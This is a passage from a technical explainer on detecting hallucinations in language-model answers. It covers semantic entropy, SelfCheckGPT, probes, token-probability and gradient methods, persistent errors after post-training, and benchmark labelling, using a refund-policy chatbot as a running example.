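The prompt version did best throughout. The NLI version came close to it on the main test but did no better than BERTScore on the harder one. The scores above 90% are high in large part because nearly three quarters of GPT-3's sentences were wrong. In a live system, where most sentences should be accurate, precision would be lower.

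The prompt version takes about 160 language-model calls per passage, because it compares each sentence with 20 samples and the passages averaged eight sentences. Using 4 samples reduces this to about 32 calls and lowers the correlation only from 0.78 to 0.76.

### Semantic entropy: grouping samples by meaning

Another approach is to measure how widely the samples are spread. *Entropy* does this for any set of probabilities. It is 0 when one outcome is certain and highest when all outcomes are equally likely. However, entropy computed directly on a model's answers can be high even when the answers differ only in wording, not in meaning.

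Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, illustrate the problem with a model that answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. If these count as three outcomes, the entropy is 0.94. The first two mean the same thing, so the model is really 90% sure of Paris, and the entropy over meanings is only 0.33. Kuhn and colleagues call this second figure *semantic entropy*. A monitor can calculate it in four steps:

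1. Draw several samples, usually ten.
2. Sort them into groups with the same meaning. Each new sample joins a group if it and a member of that group entail each other. Otherwise it starts a new group.
3. Work out each group's share of the probability.
4. Calculate the entropy of those shares.

Two answers belong in the same group only if each entails the other. "Refunds arrive within 5 working days" entails "Refunds arrive within 10 working days", but not the reverse, so these answers belong in different groups. The NLI model also receives the question with each answer, because the single word "Paris" wouldn't otherwise entail "The capital of France is Paris".

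There are two ways to carry out step 3. The probability-weighted form uses the probability *p*(*s*) that the model assigned to each sample *s*. The share of group *c* is

*P*(*c*) = sum of *p*(*s*) for the samples in *c* / sum of *p*(*s*) for all samples

Strictly, *p*(*s*) is the product of the sample's token probabilities, which shrinks with every token. Farquhar and colleagues therefore use the geometric mean of those probabilities, so that answers don't count for less just because they are long.

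The count-based form, also called *discrete* semantic entropy, needs only the text:

*P*(*c*) = number of samples in *c* / number of samples

Both forms then use the same formula, with one term for each group:

semantic entropy = −Σ *P*(*c*) ln *P*(*c*)

Suppose the shop's chatbot has to answer "How long do refunds take?" without seeing the policy. Of ten samples, six say 5 working days, three say 10 and one says 14. The count-based form gives

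−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90

The entropy is measured in *nats* because it is calculated with natural logarithms. If all ten samples agreed, the only share would be 1 and the entropy would be 0. If all ten differed, the entropy would be ln 10, or about 2.30.

For the probability-weighted form, suppose the six samples have a length-adjusted probability of 0.8 each, the three have 0.5 each and the last has 0.2. The group totals are 4.8, 1.5 and 0.2, so the shares are 0.74, 0.23 and 0.03. The entropy is 0.67, lower than the count-based 0.90 because the less probable answers carry less weight. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark of hallucination detectors, weights all samples equally when their probabilities are missing, which turns this form into the count-based one.

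Semantic entropy describes the question, not any one answer. In this example, only a minority of the answers give the correct period, 10 working days. A customer who received one of them would see the same warning as a customer who was told 5 days. A high score is therefore a reason to look the answer up, and replacing it with the most common answer would be a mistake.

### Tests on short answers

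Kuhn and colleagues tested the method on OPT, an open model with 30 billion parameters, drawing ten samples for each question. On 8,000 trivia questions that the model answered from memory, semantic entropy separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.83. On about 8,000 questions that came with a passage containing the answer, the AUROC was 0.77. The model's ten samples contained an average of 3.9 different meanings when it got a trivia question wrong and 1.9 when it got one right. Counting the meanings gave an AUROC of 0.79 on the trivia questions, but only 0.66 on the questions with a passage.

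A broader 2024 study by Farquhar and colleagues, published in *Nature*, tested six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on five datasets: trivia, general knowledge, biology and medicine, real Google queries, and simple math problems. The table shows the average AUROC over the 30 combinations of model and dataset.

| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true, after showing it the samples | 0.698 |
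| Entropy without grouping by meaning | 0.691 |
| Classifier trained on the model's hidden states | 0.687 |

The count-based form did about as well as the probability-weighted one, so an operator without the probabilities loses little. The test counted every wrong answer as a hallucination, including errors that the models repeat consistently, which semantic entropy can't detect. Semantic entropy's AUROC on unstable errors alone should therefore be higher than 0.790.

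The grouping step also causes false alarms. A model was asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. It answered "1998" in some samples and "1 October 1998" in others. Both are correct, but the year doesn't entail the exact date, so the samples fell into separate groups and the method flagged a correct answer. Whether such a difference matters depends on what the user wants to know.

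*Decoding Memories* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared semantic entropy with SelfCheckGPT on the same answers from two 7-billion-parameter models. Semantic entropy had the higher AUROC in all eight combinations of model and dataset, at 0.77 to 0.86 against 0.61 to 0.75. The questions had short answers, which suit semantic entropy, whereas SelfCheckGPT was originally tested on whole passages.

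Semantic entropy does not work on every model. *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) tested four small models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, using five samples per question. Semantic entropy tended to be higher for correct answers than for wrong ones, when it should be lower. A simpler measure of how many claims the samples share reached an AUROC of 0.638. The test had only 150 questions, but the result is a good reason to try semantic entropy on labelled answers from the model in use before relying on it.

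The samples also have to vary enough. Kuhn and colleagues got the best results at a temperature of 0.5, because higher settings made the answers more varied but less accurate. Farquhar and colleagues used a temperature of 1 and found that sampling details made little difference. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) warns that models trained to follow instructions may give much the same answer each time even when they are uncertain, which makes the entropy misleadingly low.

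### Turning a long answer into questions

Two accurate biographies of the same person can differ in almost every sentence if one covers family and the other career. Grouping whole biographies by meaning would put each in its own group. Regenerating one sentence at a time doesn't solve this, since the new sentence may be on a different topic. Farquhar and colleagues instead turn each claim into questions.

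1. A language model splits the answer into claims.
2. For each claim, a language model writes six questions that the claim would answer. The questions must not give away the facts in the claim.
3. The original model answers each question three times, in as few words as possible.
4. The monitor calculates the count-based semantic entropy of the three answers together with the original claim.
5. The average over the six questions is the claim's score.

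For the claim "Refunds arrive within 5 working days", one question could be "How long does a refund take?" Step 4 includes the original claim because three new answers of "10 working days" would agree with one another but not with the claim.

For this task, the researchers loosened the rule for matching answers to compensate for the NLI model's tendency to miss matches. Two answers count as the same if at least one entails the other and neither contradicts the other. The researchers also gave the maximum score to any question for which more than half of the answers were refusals, such as "unknown" or "not available".

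They tested this on biographies GPT-4 wrote of 21 little-known people, which contained 150 claims, 45 of them wrong. The method ranked the claims better than GPT-4 did when asked whether each one was likely to be true, with or without seeing the new answers. Most of the method's errors came from poorly targeted questions. The test was small, and the method needs 18 new answers per claim, or about 130 for a typical biography in the set. The shop's four claims would need 72.

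### What sampling costs

Ten samples form 45 pairs, so checking entailment in both directions could take 90 calls to the NLI model. The number is usually lower because each new sample has to be compared with only one member of each group. If all ten samples agree, nine comparisons (18 calls) are enough. All 90 calls are needed only when every sample has a different meaning.

Generating the samples usually takes more compute than comparing them. Kuhn and colleagues report that their NLI model compares two answers in much less time than the main model takes to write a single token. Kossen and colleagues estimate that semantic entropy takes 5 to 10 times as much compute as an ordinary answer. An operator can reduce the delay by generating the samples in parallel, but still has to pay for them. Yarin Gal, the *Nature* study's senior author, argued in a University of Oxford news item that the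 extra computation is "a small price to pay" where reliability matters.

Comparing the answers with a large language model, as Farquhar and colleagues did for short answers, takes more computation, while comparing embeddings takes less. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) groups samples whose cosine similarity exceeds 0.75, so ten samples need only ten embeddings, and its embedding model works across languages. But embeddings represent numbers poorly, so "5 working days" and "10 working days" would probably end up in the same group. The entropy would then be close to 0 even though the answers disagree in the way the shop needs to detect.

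### Semantic entropy probes

A *probe* is a small classifier that reads a model's hidden states. Kossen and colleagues trained probes to predict semantic entropy from a single answer, so a live monitor doesn't have to sample extra answers. Training takes four steps.

1. The model answers a question, and a program stores the hidden state from one of its layers near the end of the answer.
2. The model produces ten samples for the same question, and the program calculates their semantic entropy.
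3. The program labels each question "high" or "low", with the cutoff placed so that the scores within each group are as close together as possible.
4. A logistic regression, the same kind of output layer that the trained classifiers use, learns to predict the label from the hidden state.

The probe's training labels come from the samples, so nobody has to mark the answers as right or wrong. Once trained, the probe adds almost no computation to generating an answer. It predicted high or low semantic entropy with an AUROC between 0.7 and 0.95, depending on the model and dataset. It did nearly as well using the hidden state from just before the model started to write, so a system could send a risky question to a search engine or a person without generating an answer first.

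The semantic entropy probes were less accurate than full sampling at finding wrong answers. A fairer comparison is with a probe that needs the same compute but is trained on labels of whether each answer was correct. The two scored within 3 AUROC points of each other on the kinds of question used in training, but the semantic entropy probes scored 2 to 11 points higher on unfamiliar kinds. Kossen and colleagues suggest that a model's uncertainty is easier to read from its hidden states than the truth of its answer, which depends on facts outside the model. Like any check on hidden states, a probe can normally be used only by operators who run the model themselves.

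### Reusing repeated text

Samples often start with the same words. Gao and colleagues found that more than 70% of the pairs of Llama 2 samples for a question shared their opening. Several samples might begin "The capital of Brazil is", for example. A model always computes the same probabilities after the same words, so the program can store them and skip the calculation for as long as a new sample matches an earlier one.

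This part of the method doesn't change the results, but Gao and colleagues added two shortcuts that do change them in order to save more time. If the model gives a stored token a probability above 0.8, the program reuses that token instead of drawing a new one. It also reduces the randomness for tokens that mostly repeat the question, since these rarely contain the answer.

Together these changes made sampling 1.9 to 2.8 times faster and lowered the AUROC of semantic entropy by at most 0.01. In Gao and colleagues' results, SelfCheckGPT fell from 65.1 to 60.1 on one dataset, a larger loss than the 2.9 points they report as the maximum for any detector. The stored text also takes up more memory, and operators can use the method only if they run the model themselves.

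### Correcting for a small number of samples

Drawing fewer samples also saves money, but it makes the entropy less accurate, and even ten samples are often too few. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, found that ten samples usually give a lower semantic entropy than a hundred, because they miss some of the meanings the model could produce.

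Ecologists have the same problem when they estimate how many species live in a forest from a limited number of sightings. If many species have been seen only once, there are probably others that nobody has seen yet. The standard estimate of *coverage*, the share of the whole that the sample represents, is

*C* = 1 − (groups with only one sample / number of samples)

In the example with groups of 6, 3 and 1, one group has a single sample, so *C* is 0.9. Dividing the three observed meanings by 0.9 gives an estimate of 3.3 meanings in total. The corrected entropy for *n* samples is

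−Σ *C P*(*c*) ln[*C P*(*c*)] / [1 − (1 − *C P*(*c*))ⁿ]

The denominator is the chance of seeing a group at least once in *n* samples, so rare groups get extra weight to compensate for groups the sample missed. The correction raises the entropy in the example from 0.90 to 1.06.

The coverage formula fails when all the samples differ, because *C* is then 0. McCabe and colleagues therefore combine it with a second estimate calculated from the entailment probabilities between the samples. They tested the combined estimate on five models and four datasets, using the entropy of a hundred samples as the true value. With ten samples, it reduced the average squared error for all 20 pairs of model and dataset, by about 31% to 64%.

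In the same study, two estimates of the number of distinct meanings detected wrong answers better than semantic entropy did, with or without the correction. An operator could therefore report "about three different answers to this question", which staff will find easier to interpret than an entropy of 1.06 nats. All five models had 12 billion parameters or fewer, so the ranking may not hold for the largest models.

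### Rewording the question or asking a second model

Repeating the same prompt shows only how much an answer depends on chance. A monitor can also change the wording, for example from "How long do refunds take?" to "When will I get my money back?", and group the answers as before. A model that has learned the fact should give the same answer to both. Farquhar and colleagues mention rewording as a possible extension, and their method for biographies similarly asks several questions about each claim. The new wording must keep the same meaning. "When will my refund be sent?", for example, has a different correct answer if the bank takes two days to process the payment.

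Putting the question to a second model can also reveal errors that the first model repeats, as long as the second model doesn't make them too. *Verify when Uncertain* (2025) argues that methods based on one model's samples are already close to the best results that such samples allow. It therefore adds a second model and combines two measures of disagreement:

score = (1 − λ) × disagreement among the first model's samples + λ × disagreement between the two models

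The weight λ lies between 0 and 1. If the shop's chatbot always says 5 days and a second model always says 10, the first term is 0 but the second term is high. The score doesn't show which model is wrong. As with invented references, the second model should come from a different developer. To save money, the monitor can call the second model only when the first model's samples give an unclear result.

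The second model's answers are much more useful than its token probabilities for the first model's text. When Manakul and colleagues used Llama's average token probabilities to check GPT-3's passages, the correlation with human scores was 0.22, compared with 0.57 when they used GPT-3's own probabilities. They suggest that a model can give ordinary words a low probability simply because it would have phrased the sentence differently.

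### The returns example

The shop's chatbot receives the returns policy with every question, so its repeated answers show how consistently it reads the policy. Suppose the monitor runs the customer's question ten more times with the policy in the prompt. The counts in the table are invented.

The last two columns show two ways to score a claim. SelfCheckGPT's prompt version gives the share of samples that don't support the claim. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) adapts semantic entropy to single claims by sorting the samples by whether they entail the claim, contradict it or are neutral.

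| Claim | Agree | Contradict | Don't mention it | SelfCheckGPT, prompt | Entropy of the three groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. 30 days to return | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.0 | 0 |
| 2. Refund in 5 working days | 2 | 8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.50 |
| 3. Store credit for software | 1 | 3 | 6 | 0.9 | 0.90 |
| 4. Invented Act | 0 | 0 | 10 | 1.0 | 0 |

SelfCheckGPT flags all three bad claims. The entropy score flags claims 2 and 3 but is the same for the invented Act as for the correct claim 1, because the samples are unanimous in both cases. It would also be 0 for a claim that all ten samples contradict, so a monitor that uses this score should also record whether the samples agree with the claim.

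None of these scores checks the answer against the policy. If the chatbot misread the policy the same way every time, all ten samples would repeat "5 working days" and claim 2 would pass. A high score doesn't prove an error either, because the samples may differ when the policy is ambiguous or when the question has several correct answers, as "What can I return?" does.

Supplying a source also leaves less variation to measure. When Kossen and colleagues gave Llama 2 a passage containing the answer to each trivia question, its accuracy rose from 26% to 78% and its average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. Farquhar and colleagues left the source passages out of their tests because the models made too few errors when given them. Their AUROC of 0.790 therefore applies to answers from memory and may not hold for a chatbot like the shop's.

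When a source is available, comparing the answer with it works better than comparing it with repeated answers. Manakul and colleagues repeated the WikiBio experiment with the opening paragraph of the real Wikipedia article in place of the samples. The prompt version's correlation with human scores rose from 0.78 to 0.86, and its score on the harder test rose from 53% to 65%. This also takes less computation, since the shop already has the policy and doesn't have to generate ten extra answers to every question. Samples are more useful to the shop for questions that the policy doesn't cover, such as whether a customer can exchange opened software for store credit. If the chatbot's answers to that question vary, the shop should decide the answer and add it to the policy.

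## Which hallucinations do repeated answers miss?

Repeated answers reveal an error only if the error changes from one sample to the next. If all ten samples wrongly say that refunds take 5 working days, the semantic entropy is 0, just as it would be if they all correctly said 10 days. SelfCheckGPT would also score both answers at or near 0. Drawing more samples doesn't reveal this kind of error, called a *persistent error*, because the new samples repeat it.

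Farquhar and colleagues attribute some persistent errors to false statements in the training data, such as common misconceptions, and others to systematic reasoning failures. Later research suggests that the way companies turn language models into chatbots makes such errors more common.

### Post-training and confident errors

A *base model* has only learned to continue text. In *post-training*, it learns to follow instructions and give the kinds of answers people prefer. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, September 2026) compared five base models with their post-trained versions on 22,267 factual questions. It measured confidence as the geometric mean of an answer's token probabilities, and counted the wrong answers with a confidence of at least 0.95.

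Each base model gave between 38 and 104 of these confident wrong answers. The post-trained versions gave between 560 and 2,061, which is 10 to 35 times as many. The exact counts are uncertain because the paper's tables don't match. For the post-trained Qwen3 8B, one table lists 1,768 and another lists 924, though both imply at least a tenfold increase.

The developers of one version of Llama 3.1 8B published the model after every stage of post-training. Confident errors rose from 63 in the base model to 258 after training on example answers, 621 after training on human preferences, and 852 after training on tasks with checkable results. Huang and colleagues argue that preference training rewards the model for widening the gap between a preferred answer and a rejected one, however wide it already is, even when the model has never learned the relevant fact.

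They then took 1,000 confident errors from two post-trained models and drew ten samples per question at several temperatures.

| Temperature | Same error again, Mistral 7B | Same error again, Qwen3 8B | Correct answer, Mistral 7B | Correct answer, Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 94.2% | 96.1% | 1.2% | 0.8% |
| 0.5 | 82.6% | 86.8% | 3.8% | 2.6% |
| 0.7 | 68.4% | 72.3% | 7.1% | 5.9% |
| 1.0 | 44.1% | 49.5% | 12.4% | 10.8% |

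The paper describes the repetition rate as a share of errors in one place and a share of samples in another. Under either description, the models repeated most of these errors at a temperature of 0.7. Raising the temperature to 1.0 made the answers more varied but hardly improved detection. Self-consistency, which scores an answer by how many samples agree with it, had an AUROC of 0.548 for Mistral and 0.525 for Qwen. Correct answers probably became more varied too.

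Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.78 on the base models and 0.51 on the post-trained ones. The 0.51 may apply only to confident answers, since Huang and colleagues resampled only those.

### Detecting errors among confident answers

Huang and colleagues also compared detectors on 500 correct and 500 wrong answers from each of the two models, all with a confidence of at least 0.95. The table gives the AUROC for four of the detectors.

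| Detector | Mistral 7B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Self-consistency, ten samples | 0.535 | 0.516 |
| Gap between the two highest-scoring tokens | 0.609 | 0.697 |
| Average token probability | 0.661 | 0.723 |
| Final-layer entropy | 0.686 | 0.732 |

The test is designed to be difficult for self-consistency. A four-token answer with an average token probability of 0.95 has a total probability of about 0.81, so most samples will repeat it whether it is right or wrong. But an operator would also be most inclined to trust these answers.

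*Final-layer entropy* is the entropy of the model's probabilities for the next token. Even when one token has a probability of 0.95, the entropy depends on how the other tokens share the remaining 0.05. It is 0.20 nats if a single token has all of it and 0.39 nats if 50 tokens share it equally, which suggests that the model is less certain in the second case.

This was the best detector in the comparison, but it was still weak. To catch 95% of the errors, a monitor would also have to flag 85% of Mistral's correct answers and 76% of Qwen's. In a test on all the models' confident answers, rejecting the 20% with the highest entropy raised accuracy from 74.6% to 77.7% for Mistral and from 73.8% to 79.3% for Qwen. Average token probability, a simpler measure, gave the same improvement.

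### Errors that build up over a long answer

In a long answer, one invention can lead to others. If the chatbot invents the Consumer Returns Act 2019, it might go on to describe what its section 4 requires. The Act's name is now part of the text the model is continuing, so the model may write the invented details with little uncertainty.

*Reliability Scales Inversely*, from July 2026, tested this on four Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. A claim was more likely to be unsupported if the previous one was, by a factor of 1.1 for the smallest model and 1.7 for the largest. In runs of consecutive unsupported claims, the average semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower for the later claims than for the first. In the largest model, it fell from 0.255 to 0.167 nats. Semantic entropy was therefore weakest at catching the later errors, which outnumbered the first ones by 10,900 to 2,858.

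The paper offers an explanation based on the model's next-token probabilities. The entropy of these probabilities jumps at the first error but falls by half within one token, while the model's disagreement with a larger model takes three to five tokens to fall by half. Comparing the model with a second one could therefore reveal an error for longer than the first model's own uncertainty does.

The experiment compares errors only with other errors. A lower score makes an error harder to detect, but the number of missed errors also depends on the scores of correct claims. The paper leaves a direct test of detectors to future work. Claude labelled the claims using web search, and no person checked a sample of its labels.

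### Errors that no rewording corrects

A model that repeatedly gives the same wrong answer to one prompt might still answer correctly when the question is worded differently. In an October 2026 paper, Kim and colleagues audited how papers define hallucination and used this possibility to classify errors. They also tested 14 detection and correction methods on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, with questions from TriviaQA and SimpleQA.

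They label each question in three steps.

1. The model answers the original question. If the answer is correct, there is no error to classify.
2. If it is wrong, the model answers about ten rewordings that keep the meaning and add no hints. The researchers also vary the instructions and the randomness.
3. The question gets one of three labels:
   - *Semantic illusion*: at least one version produces the correct answer.
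   - *Expressed uncertainty*: no version produces the correct answer, but at least one produces a reply such as "I don't know".
   - *Confabulation*: every version produces a confident wrong answer.

The term "semantic illusion" comes from psychology. People often answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, even though they know the ark was Noah's.

Kim and colleagues started with 30 rewordings and found that about ten gave nearly the same labels as the full set, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.8. The confabulation label is always provisional, because an eleventh rewording might produce the correct answer. Even for semantic illusions, only 17% of the rewordings produced the correct answer for Gemma in the median case, and 13% for Llama, so a majority vote over the rewordings would usually keep a wrong answer.

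### Two meanings of "confabulation"

Farquhar and colleagues use "confabulation" for arbitrary errors that change when the model answers again. Kim and colleagues use it for errors that no rewording corrects, even if the wrong answers vary. The table applies both definitions to invented answers about Australia's capital, Canberra.

| Answers over many attempts and wordings | Type of error | Farquhar and colleagues | Kim and colleagues |
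|---|---|---|---|
| Always Sydney | Persistent | Not a confabulation | Confabulation |
| Sydney, Melbourne or Perth | Unstable | Confabulation | Confabulation |
| Usually Sydney, sometimes Canberra | Unstable | Confabulation | Semantic illusion |

Semantic entropy misses the first case but can detect the second, so a detector's results on Kim and colleagues' confabulations don't measure only its performance on persistent errors.

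### Is "I don't know" a hallucination?

Kim and colleagues argue that confident errors should be distinguished from replies that express uncertainty, because a confident error gives the reader no warning. Of 24 researchers they surveyed, all first authors of papers on hallucination, 23 agreed, but only four had made the distinction in their own work.

To see how much this matters, Kim and colleagues labelled the errors twice. The second time, they instructed the model to say "I don't know" if it was uncertain. The table shows how common each label was and how seven uncertainty-based detectors performed on average. A higher score means the detectors rated the answer more likely to be a hallucination.

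| | Semantic illusion | Confabulation | Expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of errors, without the instruction | 62% | 36% | 2% |
| Share of errors, with it | 64% | 4% | 32% |
| Average score, without it | 0.43 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| Average score, with it | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.57 |
| Errors missed, without it | 35.6% | 34.2% | 22.9% |
| Errors missed, with it | 35.9% | 50.4% | 30.8% |

The instruction moved most confabulations into the "expressed uncertainty" group. The detectors gave that group the highest scores both times, but missed half of the remaining confabulations. A benchmark that counts every wrong or missing answer as a hallucination can therefore make a detector look better at finding confident errors than it is.

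The 50.4% miss rate is an average over very different methods, with a standard deviation of 33.5 points, so some methods missed far fewer errors and others far more. It also covers only the 4% of errors that kept the label. Because it counts only wrong answers, it doesn't show how often a method flags correct ones.

High scores for expressed uncertainty may also be less of a failure than Kim and colleagues suggest. A question gets this label if the model admits uncertainty when answering any version of it, but the detectors used only the original version. Some of the answers they flagged may have been confident and wrong, and a business would want to catch those.

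An "I don't know" reply leaves the customer without an answer but doesn't misinform them, so a monitor should record it with refusals and other quality problems, separately from false claims. A hedged reply such as "I'm not sure, but maybe 5 working days" is harder to classify. Kim and colleagues count it as expressed uncertainty, but it still contains a wrong number that a customer might rely on, so a check against the policy should flag it.

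### Signals from a single answer

Kim and colleagues also grouped the detectors by the kind of uncertainty they measure. Detectors that rely on uncertainty expressed in the answer were the worst at detecting confabulations, and those that use the model's internal state were the best. The groups contained only two to four methods each and overlapped, so this is weak evidence for looking beyond the text of the answers.

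Three recent methods need only one answer. They differ in the access they require.

| Signal | Access needed | Extra computation | When the score is ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities over time | The 20 highest token probabilities at each step | A small classifier | After the answer |
| Probe on hidden states | The model's hidden states | Almost none | As the model writes each token |
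| Gradient sensitivity | The model's parameters | Extra passes through the model, forwards and backwards | After the answer |

### Token probabilities over time

Suppose the six tokens in "Refunds arrive within 5 working days" each have a probability of 0.95, except "5", which has 0.40. The average is 0.86, the same as if all six tokens had a probability of 0.86, so it doesn't show that "5" is doubtful.

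*HALT* (Shapiro, Taneja and Goel, 2026) uses the whole sequence of token probabilities. For each token, its detector receives the 20 highest probabilities and five values calculated from them, including the rank of the chosen token and how evenly the probability is spread over the alternatives. A classifier with 5 million parameters processes this sequence in both directions and calculates its score from the 15% of positions where its internal response is strongest.

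The order of the tokens matters. Classifiers that received only summary statistics reached a macro-F1 of at most 43%, while HALT reached 67%. *Macro-F1* averages the F1 for hallucinated answers and the F1 for sound ones, so a detector can't do well by flagging everything. LettuceDetect, the token classifier described earlier, scored 64% on the same collection of ten task types. On RAGTruth, which is closer to the shop's situation, LettuceDetect scored 80% and HALT 66%.

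Most of these tests used answers written by people or by models other than Llama 3.1 8B. Shapiro and colleagues ran these answers through Llama and recorded the probability it assigned to each token, so the results measure how predictable the text was to Llama, not how certain the writer was. They also tested HALT on answers that Llama wrote, and took the AUROC figures for other methods from an earlier paper.

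| Dataset | HALT | SelfCheckGPT, NLI | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA (conversations about a passage) | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| SQuAD (questions about Wikipedia passages) | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| XSUM (news summaries) | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.47 |

HALT doesn't consistently beat repeated sampling, but it needs much less computation. An operator can use it with a model on another company's servers if the interface returns token probabilities. Each model needs its own detector, which takes minutes to train on one chip. When Shapiro and colleagues applied the Llama detector to Qwen's probabilities, macro-F1 fell from 67% to 54%, not far above the 51% they report for random guessing.

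None of these tests measures persistent errors separately. Huang and colleagues' results suggest that token probabilities carry some information about these errors, but HALT would need to be tested separately on confident answers.

### Probes that flag invented names

In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to flag invented names, dates and citations while the model is writing. These probes learn from labels of what is true, whereas semantic entropy probes learn to predict disagreement between samples and so should miss errors that the model repeats across samples. Training the new probes takes four steps.

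1. The model writes long, detailed answers to thousands of questions on subjects such as biography, science and law.
2. Claude searches the web for each name, date or citation in the answers and labels it as supported or not. Items with too little evidence count as hallucinated.
3. Each token gets the label of the item it belongs to.
4. The probe learns to predict the label from the token's hidden state in one of the last layers.

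A wrong item often contains only one wrong token. In "born in 2002", for example, the error may be only in the final "02". Training therefore begins by scoring every token and gradually shifts to the highest-scoring token in each item. That token also determines the item's final score.

On long answers by the post-trained model Llama 3.3 70B, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.71 for a version of semantic entropy adapted to long text. Adding small trainable components to the model's layers raised the AUROC to 0.90. These components can change what the model writes, so Obeso and colleagues add a penalty during training to limit this. Probes trained on long answers also worked on short ones, but probes trained only on short answers did worse on long ones.

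Errors in Claude's labels make these scores less certain. A person who checked 50 items agreed with Claude on 84% of them. In a separate test with 904 planted errors, Claude found 80.6% and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged items. The probe may have learned some of Claude's mistakes, which the test would then count as correct.

Obeso and colleagues didn't report results for persistent errors separately, but Huang and colleagues trained simpler probes on 2,000 correct and 2,000 wrong answers, all with a confidence of at least 0.95. The probes' AUROC ranged from 0.73 to 0.82, depending on the layer and the version of Mistral 7B. This is higher than any detector scored for Mistral in their comparison on confident answers, though the two tests used different sets of answers.

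In the shop example, a probe of this kind might flag the invented Act. It is less suited to catching the wrong refund period, because it learns to detect items that are false in the world rather than items that contradict a supplied policy.

### Gradient sensitivity

Liew, Tan and Abdul Majeed (2026), in *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations*, designed a method to detect persistent errors, which they call "stubborn hallucinations". It uses the *gradient*, a list of numbers showing how a small change in each parameter would affect the probability of the answer. They hypothesise that a model learns a real fact from many contexts, so small disturbances hardly affect it, while a memorised error is more fragile.

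1. The model answers a question such as "Who directed Inception?", and a separate program picks out the name in the answer.
2. The method calculates the gradient **g** for that name, using only the parameters in the last block of layers.
3. It adds random noise to the question's embeddings and calculates a second gradient, **g**′, for the same name.
4. It combines the size of the first gradient with the change in direction:

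score = ‖**g**‖ × (1 − cos(**g**, **g**′))

If ‖**g**‖ is 2 and the cosine is 0.9, the score is 0.2. If the noise turns the gradient further and the cosine falls to 0.3, the score rises to 1.4, and the answer is more likely to be wrong.

Liew and colleagues tested the method on persistent errors by drawing five samples per question and keeping only the questions with highly consistent answers. The table shows the AUROC on those questions.

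| Model and dataset | Gradient sensitivity | Semantic entropy | Count-based semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, TriviaQA | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| Llama 2 7B, SQuAD | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Llama 2 7B, Natural Questions | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Llama 3 8B, TriviaQA | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Llama 3 8B, SQuAD | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Llama 3 8B, Natural Questions | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.76 |

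Gradient sensitivity did best every time, but twice by only about 0.01. Semantic entropy stayed above 0.5, which suggests that the remaining answers still varied a little. The labels are also imperfect, because Liew and colleagues decided whether an answer matched the reference using BERTScore, which often misses wrong numbers.

An operator needs the model's parameters to calculate gradients, which rules out models available only through another company's interface. The extra passes may also make the method too slow for live use. Liew and colleagues warn that it may flag rare but true facts, since a model may have memorised them from only a few examples. The method also needs a named item to measure, so it might not be able to score the shop's wrong refund period in "Refunds arrive within 5 working days", which contains no name.

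## How accurate are detectors on real answers?

The accuracy figures in the previous sections come from *benchmarks*, collections of answers that people or programs have labelled as hallucinated or sound. The same detector can do well on one benchmark and badly on another, partly because the errors come from different places. Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, distinguish three origins:

- *Natural*: a model does an ordinary task, and annotators look for mistakes in its answers. RAGTruth is an example.
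- *Semi-natural*: researchers make mistakes more likely, for instance by withholding the passage that contains the answer, but don't dictate them.
- *Synthetic*: researchers insert errors into correct text or tell a model to write something false. HaluEval is an example.

Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* that synthetic errors are popular because natural ones are infrequent, unpredictable and expensive to label. A program that inserts an error can also record exactly which words are false.

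The labels can still be wrong. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* that a model told to hallucinate may write something true, and that the supposedly sound answers may contain unintended errors nobody looked for. False answers generated from the same instruction may also share a style, which a detector can learn to recognise without checking any facts.

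### TRIVIA+

Chen's team built a benchmark of natural errors, TRIVIA+, in five steps.

1. They took questions and source texts from five existing collections, covering subjects such as Wikipedia, web searches and COVID-19 research.
2. A large commercial model answered the questions. The team kept those where its answer shared few words with the reference answer, because such answers are more likely to be wrong.
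3. Two smaller models, Gemma 7B and Mixtral 8x7B, answered the same questions.
4. Annotators labelled each sentence as supported, contradicted, not mentioned or supplementary. The last label covers remarks such as "This is based on my understanding of the article".
5. An answer counts as hallucinated if it has at least one contradicted or unmentioned sentence.

For the first third of the data, two people labelled each answer. If they disagreed, two more labelled it, and if there was still no clear majority, another two did, so some answers had six annotators. The team then dropped the least reliable annotators and had three people label each remaining answer. Even trained annotators were individually only about 77% accurate, and their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.46 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

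The result is 3,224 answers, 35% of them hallucinated. Step 2 inflates that share, so the 35% doesn't measure how often the models hallucinate in ordinary use. The sources average 9,300 characters, compared with 1,300 in the question-answering part of RAGTruth.

### Five kinds of detector on four datasets

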